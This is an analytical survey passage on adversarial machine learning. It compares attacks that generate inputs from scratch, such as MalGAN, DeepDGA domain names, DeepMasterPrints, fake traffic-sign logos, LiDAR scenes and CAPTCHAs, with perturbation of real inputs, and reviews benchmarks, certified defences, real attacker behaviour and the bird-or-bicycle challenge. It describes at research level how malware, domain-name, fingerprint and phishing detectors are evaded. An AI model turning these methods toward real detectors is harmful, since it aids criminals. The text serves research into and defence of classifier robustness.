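The name MalGAN suggests a model that generates malware, but it perturbs existing malware. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, start from the feature vector m of a real malicious program, which records whether the program calls each of 160 system functions. The generator takes m and some random numbers and proposes a vector o of functions to add. The result is

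m′ = m OR o

so every 1 in m remains a 1. Hu and Tan allow only additions because removing a call might stop the program from working. Gradients can't pass through zeros and ones, so during training they replace OR with the larger of the two values and leave o unrounded.

Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses, but not what model it is. They therefore train a substitute on the detector's outputs and train the generator to fool the substitute, much as AdvGAN does in its black-box attack. The substitute replaces a GAN's discriminator but only imitates the detector's outputs, so nothing in the generator's loss rewards vectors that resemble real programs or limits how many functions the generator adds.

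After MalGAN altered the test malware's vectors, a random forest's detection rate fell from 95.38% to 0.19%. Four of the other five detectors caught none of the altered malware, and the fifth caught 0.16%. When MalGAN and the detectors were trained on different programs, the highest detection rate was 2.11%.

These rates are for vectors rather than files. Because MalGAN only adds features, a working program with roughly the right features probably exists, but building it could bring side effects, and the result might be fragile. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for adding calls or permissions that the program doesn't use, because a defender can find and remove these without machine learning.

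Later versions of MalGAN start from real malware too. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes one that adds features of harmless software to a malicious file, and another that alters the file's bytes. A malware author already has a program that does what they want, and small additions are the easiest way to keep it working. If they generated a feature vector from random numbers instead, they would have to write a new program to match it.

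### Domain names and fingerprints that belong to no one

Some malware contacts its operator through domain names that a domain generation algorithm computes from a shared seed. A defender has to block all of the names, because the operator needs to register only one. Defenders therefore try to detect machine-generated names from their letters. The usual method of perturbing a real input doesn't suit this task, because the algorithm has to supply many new names and reproduce them exactly from the seed.

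In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) trained an autoencoder on a million popular domain names and then reused its two halves as a GAN. The decoder became the generator, with a new first layer that turns 20 random numbers into a code. The encoder became the discriminator, with a new last layer that predicts whether a name is real. They froze everything else and trained these two layers against each other.

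The new first layer keeps each number in the code between the lowest and highest values found among real names:

y = a · v_max + (1 − a) · v_min

Here a is between 0 and 1. If the first number in the codes for real names ranges from −2 to 3, a = 0.4 gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. Staying within these ranges keeps the decoder's inputs near codes it has learned to handle, though the box they define can still contain regions with no codes for real names. The trained model produced names such as "laner" and "gyldles", and less pronounceable ones such as "yhujq".

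Anderson and colleagues tested the names on an independent detector, a random forest with hand-designed features such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. After training on DeepDGA and ten existing algorithms, it detected 48% of DeepDGA's names and between 85% and 100% of each other algorithm's. They claim a 25-fold improvement in avoiding detection, based on the 98% detection rate their text gives for the next-hardest algorithms, but their table gives 85% for the hardest of the ten. By the table's figures, the detector missed DeepDGA's names about three and a half times as often as that algorithm's (52% compared with 15%). A detector trained only to separate DeepDGA's names from real ones missed 1 in 14.

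They also tested whether the names could help a defender recognise new algorithms. They withheld one existing algorithm at a time and trained the random forest on the other nine, once with 10,000 DeepDGA names and once without. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of real names. They report that adding the DeepDGA names raised the average detection rate from 68% to 70%, but the ten rates in their table average 82% without the names and 83% with them. Four rates rose, four stayed the same and two fell, so the benefit was small at best.

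No one has to check the labels of these domain names, because every name is machine-generated, just as the false accounting entries of Schreyer and colleagues were false however they looked. A name is usable only if its characters are permitted and it is available to register. DeepDGA's decoder can output only permitted characters, but Anderson and colleagues report no test of whether the names were available.

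Fingerprint recognition is another task without a natural source. Phone sensors are small and record only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. Earlier researchers had found "MasterPrints", partial prints that happen to match many people. Some were real prints, and others were synthetic templates, which list the points where ridges end or fork. These templates exist only in feature space, and images rebuilt from them tend to look artificial.

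Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, trained a GAN on real fingerprints, then searched its input codes for a complete fingerprint image that would match as many people as possible. The matching software gives no gradients, so they used an evolutionary search that learns which numbers in the code should change together. The search ran for three days for each print.

The software's security setting is its false match rate, the probability that it wrongly matches prints from two different fingers. At a rate of 0.1%, Bontrager and colleagues matched 23% of the people in their dataset, and at 1% they matched 77%. Each person had 12 partial prints on file, so an average print from someone else would match at most 12 × 0.1% = 1.2% of people at the stricter setting and 12% at the looser one. The generated prints therefore matched at least 19 times as many people as an average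 print would at the stricter setting, and at least 6 times as many at the looser one.

A generated fingerprint belongs to no one, so every match is a mistake. The search could therefore count mistakes automatically, without the label problem that generated digits have. The image also has to pass as a fingerprint, so the GAN is trained on real ones.

### False traffic signs and generated street scans

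An object detector finds and labels the objects in a picture. Attackers often try to hide an object from it or change the label, but they can also make it report an object that isn't there. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) generated company logos that traffic-sign detectors reported as signs. Unlike fooling images, logos are things people expect to see on vans and billboards.

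They used a ready-made GAN that had learned to draw logos. The search starts from a random code, pastes the resulting logo onto a street photograph, and changes the code to minimise

L₀ + κ · L₁

L₀ falls as the detector becomes more confident that the picture contains the chosen kind of sign. L₁ keeps the code typical of those the GAN saw in training, which came from a standard normal distribution. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the current code,

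L₁ = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − ½

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 0.81 if σ doubles to 2. Without L₁, the logos looked visibly worse. Unlike the search of Song and colleagues, the term does not keep the code close to its starting point. This isn't necessary because any logo will do as long as it isn't a traffic sign.

Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded 67% and 76% of the time against two accurate detectors, but only 5% of the time against a third. The third was much worse at finding real signs, so a detector that is hard to fool this way isn't necessarily a good one. Between 17% and 64% of the logos made for one detector also fooled another.

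Kotuliak and colleagues then printed nine logos, three for each detector, and photographed each from six positions. The six logos made for the two accurate detectors fooled their intended detector in 34 of 36 photographs, with at least 84% confidence. The three made for the weaker detector fooled it in 8 of 18, often with low confidence. No detector found a sign in either of two ordinary logos. These are small numbers, but few attacks that generate inputs from scratch have been tested physically.

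The label of a generated logo is less certain than the label of a fingerprint that belongs to no one. Kotuliak and colleagues assume that a GAN trained on logos always draws logos, and they judged the results by eye, without a user study. But the search may select logos that really do resemble danger signs. A driver might also briefly mistake a triangular logo with a red border for a danger sign.

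Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, generate the whole scene. LiDAR measures distances with a laser, and a range image stores them in a grid of 64 by 1,024 pixels. A segmentation network then labels every pixel, for example as road or car. The diffusion model generates new measurements without a source scan, but it takes the layout from a real scan's label map, which specifies where the road, cars and buildings should be.

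The attack adds the gradient of the segmentation error to the denoising steps, as ScoreAdv does with a classifier's gradient. By default, Bouras and colleagues start adding it halfway through denoising, once the scene has taken shape. As before, s is the guidance strength.

The measure of success is the fall in mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the label map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the network labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 car pixels, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. mIoU is the average over all classes. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and lower is better for both.

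| Attack | Fall in mIoU, attacked network (%) | Fall in mIoU, other network (%) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.016 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasise that their guided diffusion attack at s = 6 transfers better than SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation, at ε = 0.004. But at ε = 0.016, SegPGD did more damage to both networks than guided diffusion did at either strength in the table, and its FRID was lower. FGSM also did more damage than guided diffusion at s = 6, with nearly the same FRID. All the perturbation attacks altered generated scans, so the experiment compares two ways of attacking synthetic scenes and provides little evidence about attacks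 on real ones.

The networks, which were trained on real scans, also did badly on generated scans before any attack, with mIoU of only 9.19% and 18.91%. The percentages in the table are relative to those low scores. The networks did better on some common classes, such as cars, where at s = 6 the score fell from 42% to 6% on the attacked network and from 69% to 31% on the other.

Bouras and colleagues count an error wherever a network's prediction differs from the label map, but they did not have people check that the finished scan still matches the map. If the guidance erases a car, a network that correctly finds no car still gets a lower score. The missing car would also lower every other network's score, which would look like good transferability. This could explain part of the attack's advantage over the smallest SegPGD perturbations, which leave the scene almost unchanged.

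These scans would also be hard to use against a real car, because the attacker would have to replace everything the sensor measures, whereas a printed logo only has to be placed by the road. Generated scans are better suited to engineers who want to test a segmentation network on many scenes, provided the network already works on ordinary generated scans.

### CAPTCHAs that machines misread

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as choosing the picture of a goldfish, that a website uses to tell people from automated programs. Here the website wants adversarial inputs, because pictures that people can recognize but classifiers can't would keep the programs out. Websites could make them by adding noise to existing photographs, but Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* that copyright limits the supply of photographs and that strong noise makes them unpleasant to use.

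Their method starts from a class name. A language model expands it into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl", and a diffusion model draws the scene. Single words often led to wrong or unrealistic pictures. During denoising, gradients from three known classifiers push the picture towards a wrong class. (Du and colleagues describe a second push towards the class ranked second, but the loss they print pushes away from it.)

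Five sets of three classifiers were used to guide generation, and the pictures were then tested on seven classifiers. The three guiding classifiers misread every picture. The other four misread between 95.4% and 99.4%, with an average of 97.7%, although the paper's text gives the rate as above 99% for all combinations. A simpler version guided by ResNet-50 alone fooled five other classifiers between 61% and 89% of the time.

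The high rates may not hold for an unknown classifier. Du and colleagues' published algorithm stops generating as soon as the target classifier mislabels the picture, so it uses that classifier's answers. A website can't consult an intruder's classifier. Du and colleagues also give no error rate for ordinary pictures from the same prompts, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the attack caused. The seven classifiers are older designs that choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas an intruder could use a general-purpose model that can also describe a picture.

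The most important omission is that Du and colleagues didn't have people try to solve the CAPTCHAs, since a CAPTCHA that people fail is worse than none. Such a test would be easy to run. They claim that the pictures look ordinary, but their only measure of this is the CLIP score, which compares a neural network's representations of the picture and the prompt. They also use CLIP's gradients to guide the picture, so the score partly measures how well that guidance worked.

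### Which tasks favour generation?

The table compares what each method starts from with the evidence that its outputs have the right label or function.

| Method | Starts from | Correct answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGAN | Features of real malware | Malicious | Existing features are kept |
| DeepDGA | Random numbers | Machine-generated | True by construction |
| DeepMasterPrints | Random code | Matches no one | True by construction |
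| False traffic signs | Random code, on a real background | Not a traffic sign | Researchers' own judgement |
| LiDAR scenes | Noise and a real label map | The label map | None after the attack |
| CAPTCHAs | Noise and a written prompt | The class in the prompt | CLIP score |

Generation from scratch makes most sense when the attacker doesn't need to preserve a particular object. A MasterPrint should match many people, so the attacker doesn't need to preserve any one person's fingerprint. But a malware author already has a working program and wants to keep it.

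The attacker or tester also has to control the whole input. Someone who registers a domain name chooses every letter, and a website chooses every pixel of its CAPTCHA. On a road, an attacker can add an object but can't replace the whole scene, so the method of Kotuliak and colleagues is closer to a usable attack than a generated LiDAR scan is.

The outputs must be easy to check, and this condition varies more between domains than the others. Software can check a domain name's characters instantly, but checking a program means confirming that it runs, and checking a CAPTCHA means confirming that people can read it. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, conclude that no single measure of quality suits all generated data, and that the probability a model assigns to an output often doesn't match people's judgement of it. Each new domain therefore needs its own check.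 Generation is safest when the way an input is made determines its correct label, because strengthening the attack then can't introduce unnoticed labelling errors.

Generation from scratch is more useful when many different inputs are needed, because a trained generator can keep producing them after the real examples run out. This applies to domain names, CAPTCHAs and test scenes. Variety matters less for MasterPrints, where a single good print may justify three days of searching.

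Even a task that meets all of these conditions may not need a generative model. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) contrasts DeepDGA with CharBot, a later algorithm for evading the same kind of detector by changing just two random characters in a real domain name.

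## Why do most attacks and robustness tests still perturb real inputs?

CharBot is a more typical attack than DeepDGA. Most researchers test a classifier by taking real inputs whose labels they know, altering them within a fixed limit, and counting the classifier's mistakes.

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes *RobustBench* (2020) as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their performance under AutoAttack, the set of perturbation attacks that Roy and colleagues compared with TAIGen. A classifier's rank would therefore not fall even if it misclassified every image from some generator.

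Commercial tools also seem to work mainly by perturbing real inputs. Dreadnode, which sells tools for testing the security of AI systems, documents eleven evasion attacks, five for numerical inputs such as images and six for text. All eleven alter a real input, for example by changing one number at a time, adding typing errors or replacing the words that most affect the prediction.

Official terminology also assumes perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that evasion attacks "require the modification of testing samples". Its list of six attacker capabilities does not include making an input from scratch. It describes the capability that covers inputs for evasion attacks, control of the test data, as adding perturbations to test samples.

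Perturbing real inputs is a well-established practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules, in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls this the "standard" threat model and adds that it is unclear how it applies to systems in actual use.

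### The label comes with the input

Gilmer and colleagues write the usual measure of a classifier's weakness as

E over (x, y) of [f(x + δ) ≠ y]

Here x is a real input with label y, and δ is the most harmful perturbation within ε that the attack can find. The bracket is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average is an error rate. Because x is already labeled, a computer can do the whole calculation.

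Without the label that a perturbed image keeps from its original, people would have to label each generated image. If three people labelled each of 10,000 images, testing one classifier would take 30,000 judgements. Images made to fool one classifier often don't fool another, so ranking ten classifiers might require a new set for each, or 300,000 judgements in total. Adversarial training would require even more. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes through them, the defender needs 5 million adversarial images, each made against the current version of the classifier, and people could not label them in time. Dunn and colleagues relied on the intended labels instead.

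Being able to reuse a real input's label matters most for photographs, handwriting and text, where only people can say what an input shows. For DeepDGA's domain names and the DeepMasterPrints, researchers could count successes automatically without starting from a real input.

### One limit for everyone

Using the same limit ε on perturbation size also makes results comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a typical limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. They consider resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

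A classifier must withstand perturbations to withstand unrestricted attacks, because every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of test images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. An attacker who may submit any image can use the same altered images, so the classifier's accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than 60% and may be far lower. Perturbation tests can therefore reveal that a classifier is vulnerable to unrestricted attacks, but they can't establish how it would handle an entirely new image.

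The same reasoning can be used to check unrestricted attacks. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker, which usually means that the stronger attack was badly run. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues' latent search fooled an undefended network less often than PGD did, even though unrestricted examples include everything PGD can produce. The lower rate measures how well the search works and is weak evidence about the network.

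Using the same ε does not guarantee a fair comparison, however, because ε is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255. Two images can also be the same distance from an original even though one looks slightly brighter and the other badly damaged.

Tests based on δ can also overstate robustness, because finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, and no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Researchers instead use the worst perturbation their attack finds, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three studies had shown by 2018 that 18 published defences were less robust than reported. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later study that bypassed 13 defences. Researchers could discover these mistakes because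 they shared a common rule, but the rule didn't prevent them.

### Proofs need a boundary

Researchers also have reason to keep ε because a certified defence's certificate covers only inputs within a stated distance of a given one. Randomised smoothing, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the three most promising kinds of defence, has the same limit. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

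Suppose there are two classes, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the classifier answers "panda" on a share p of the noisy copies. Then no change to the original image shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84, the limit is about 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, every pixel could then change by 0.25/√784, or about 0.009.

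The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. An image generated from scratch has no original whose cloud it must overlap with. A defender could instead limit the latent codes and try to prove that f gives the intended label to everything a generator produces from them. But that proof would apply to only one generator and would have to assume that the generator always produces an image of the intended class.

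The region around the test images is also a tiny part of the space of all possible images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) considers 40,152 test images of 229 by 229 pixels and allows each pixel to take about 32 of its 256 possible values. It estimates that at most 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images lies in this region, though its own formula gives about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither figure is very informative, because nearly all possible images look like static. No one knows how to calculate the relevant figure, which is the share of recognisable images that lie near a test image.

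### Less work, and little room for improvement

A perturbation attack on an image classifier needs only the classifier and some labelled images, whereas most of the early attacks with GANs and autoencoders required training a generator first. This extra work was hard to justify for undefended networks, because PGD already fools them almost every time.

Both of these reasons have become weaker. Attackers can now download diffusion models that cover most everyday subjects, though they may still have to train their own to generate bank transactions or network traffic. Perturbation is also no longer nearly certain to work once the defender has trained against it. On the MNIST network trained to resist PGD, AT-GAN's counted success rate was far higher than PGD's. Generated inputs are most useful for testing such networks, but that is also where people most need to check an attack's apparent successes.

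### An attacker with something to deliver

Attackers often need to get a particular object past the classifier, such as a working piece of malware. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Does the attack need a given starting input? |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no one can detect | None found | Yes |
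| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match | Yes |
| Anything that looks innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and human guards | No |
| Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam or malware | No |
| Anything at all | A face or mask that unlocks a stolen phone | No |

A pirate showing a sports match is the clearest case of an attacker who has to alter a real input, because viewers want to see that particular match and a newly generated one would be useless. But viewers will tolerate cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, and these changes can be far larger than any ε that researchers use. The need to deliver particular content therefore explains why an attacker would perturb a real input, but not why the perturbation should be small.

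Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. They accept that subtlety can help, since it may let an attacker deny the attack or continue it longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one.

Spammers, by contrast, have long made inputs from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an image that a spammer made to get an advertisement past a filter. The spammer had no original image to preserve and could have used any other picture that carried the same message. Such attackers are a reason to test with new inputs, though they may not need a GAN to make them.

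Both methods take more effort than simpler attacks. Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Making a new sign with an unusual font, as Song and colleagues imagine, would take even more effort than adding stickers to an existing one.

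They also question the value of the defence, since self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs, and a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads ordinary signs more often is not obviously an improvement. *VanillaBench* reports that recent defended classifiers come closer than early ones to the accuracy of undefended classifiers, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

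Another of their questions, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, is particularly important for generators. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender trains the classifier, the defender can collect examples of its output and train the classifier to recognise them. A generator that never changes is such a method, and Dunn and colleagues gave this as the reason the latent search failed against a classifier trained on its images. An attacker who can keep adapting to the classifier is much harder to defend against, whether the inputs are perturbed or new.

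### What attackers do in practice

To find out whether small perturbations are common in crime, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they report that they found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or to the use of gradients.

They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 pages, according to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, though Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers picked out 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector and found that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping,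 masking and blurring images.

The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it excludes fully successful attacks, which would make the detector confident that the page was harmless. The study shows that simple tricks are common among borderline cases, but it can't show how many attackers use gradients successfully. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

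Their other two cases help explain why attackers might not bother. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam defences had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and the system did not give its verdict immediately. An attacker would have to get past every layer and would learn little from each attempt.

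Researchers rarely take such costs into account. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' own time.

None of this favours generation from scratch, because the latent search, AT-GAN and ScoreAdv also use gradients, and criminals who don't calculate gradients may still perturb what they already have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, says that the most practical attacks are blind perturbations made without access to the detector. It adds no new incidents, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*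 (2025) also assumes that an attacker without gradients would try random changes to a file and keep the best one.

The real crimes that Vassilev and colleagues describe do not fit neatly into either method. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many of them to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used pictures or videos of others, or submitted deepfakes. In 2022, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

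Of these, a deepfake is the closest to a generated adversarial input, because it comes from a generative model. But its maker usually wants it to look like a particular person. If people would also mistake it for that person, the system has accepted a good forgery rather than made the kind of mistake that defines an adversarial input. The 80,000 cases were attempts, and Vassilev and colleagues don't say how many used deepfakes or how many succeeded.

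Vassilev and colleagues also describe successful "real-world" attacks on commercial malware and spam detectors, but researchers carried these out as demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found similar cases in MITRE ATLAS, a well-known public catalogue, and observed that it was often unclear who would want to carry out such an attack. The number of papers on a method is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals use it. The newest crime that Vassilev and colleagues describe in their 2025 guide dates from 2022, so the guide can't show whether attackers' habits have changed since.

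### A contest without a limit

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce FGSM, co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' critique. He also joined Brown and colleagues in proposing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, a public contest in which attackers could submit any image they liked.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defender's classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake was enough to break it. To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the rules let them abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and required correct answers on the rest. They could abstain without limit on attackers' images. Attackers would have complete access to each classifier, including its code and parameters.

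Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human labelling let the challenge accept arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images. At least three people would judge each image, and all of them had to say that it definitely showed one of the challenge's two objects and definitely not the other. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Paintings and toys did not count, but photorealistic renderings did, so a good enough generated image would have qualified.

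These rules made the labels more reliable by excluding most of what makes pictures difficult, but borderline images could still get through. If each judge has an even chance of saying that an odd picture is definitely a bird and definitely not a bicycle, all three will say so one time in eight. A team that submitted ten such pictures, the daily limit, would have a 74% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the classifier had confidently answered "bicycle" for that picture, the attacker would have won because of lucky votes.

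For this reason, defenders could appeal to a review board, which would either find more judges or decide itself. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also recheck every submitted image to confirm that the judges had been right to reject the failures. One team sending ten images a day for 90 days would produce 900 images and at least 2,700 judgements. AutoAttack needs no judges or review board, and anyone can rerun it and get nearly the same result.

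Half of the prize fund would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the rest would go to successful attackers. Brown and colleagues had not yet decided how much money to offer. The amount would have affected what a win meant, since a defence could survive because it was strong or because few skilled people had tried to break it. The contest would also class each defence only as "broken" or "unbroken", so two that failed in the same week would look equally bad, even if one had taken far more effort to break.

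The organisers began with a warm-up that used perturbations of real images. It had 1,000 examples with small pixel changes (the SPSA attack), 1,000 with shifts and rotations, and 100 from the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's answers. The table gives some results from the organisers' page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, as percentages of correct answers when each classifier abstained on 20% of the images.

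| Classifier | Ordinary images | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, no defence | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A classifier could get a perfect score in the warm-up without being ready for arbitrary images. Brown and colleagues showed that a defender could easily stop both pixel attacks by adding a little random noise to each image and rounding the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary that one attack follows, and the rounding hides the slope that the other measures, but neither makes the classifier better at recognising birds. The researchers intended the full contest to expose such tricks, because attackers could respond to each defence.

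The full contest apparently never started. On their page, the organisers say they are checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch, and they report no contest results or prize. A copy in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, dates this announcement to April 2020. In December 2025, another catalogue, Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, still listed 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the contest's code. The organisers' page doesn't explain the delay, so it is unclear whether the difficulty of judging images caused it.

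### Should researchers drop the limit?

Rando and colleagues advise against abandoning small, well-defined problems. Their paper is mainly about language models, for which researchers usually let attackers submit any input, and they argue that this has made attacks and defences harder to compare. In image classification, the correct answer depends on the picture, so swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack. Researchers therefore needed a rule for what had to stay the same, and they used ε, a limit on the size of the perturbation, as a rough substitute for visual similarity. Even with this limit, they had not solved the problem after ten years. Rando and colleagues see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on this one.

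They also describe the opposing view, that ε was always a simplification and the field is right to consider attackers who ignore it. On this view, the new problems look harder because they are closer to real security problems.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes. Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems for scientific understanding, and accept that a less precise demonstration can be worthwhile when the possible harm is clear. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to test small perturbations, which is to compare machines with people. A classifier that beats people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing after changes that would hardly affect a person, and this is worth knowing even if no attacker ever makes such changes. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly limit their criticism to papers that claim to improve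 security, which they say should name a real system and a plausible attacker.

The bird-or-bicycle task complicates Rando and colleagues' advice. It was a narrow problem with precise rules and no ε, yet its results would still have depended on judges, appeals and the efforts of whoever chose to take part. A problem also needs an easy, repeatable way to find the right answer. One option is to build test images with a graphics program, so that the correct label is known from the start and an attacker can freely change the shape, position and lighting without anyone having to label the result. The 2022 study that found very few adversarial examples in latent space used images with a known generative process. But its images were much simpler than photographs, and a classifier that handles them well may still fail on photographs.
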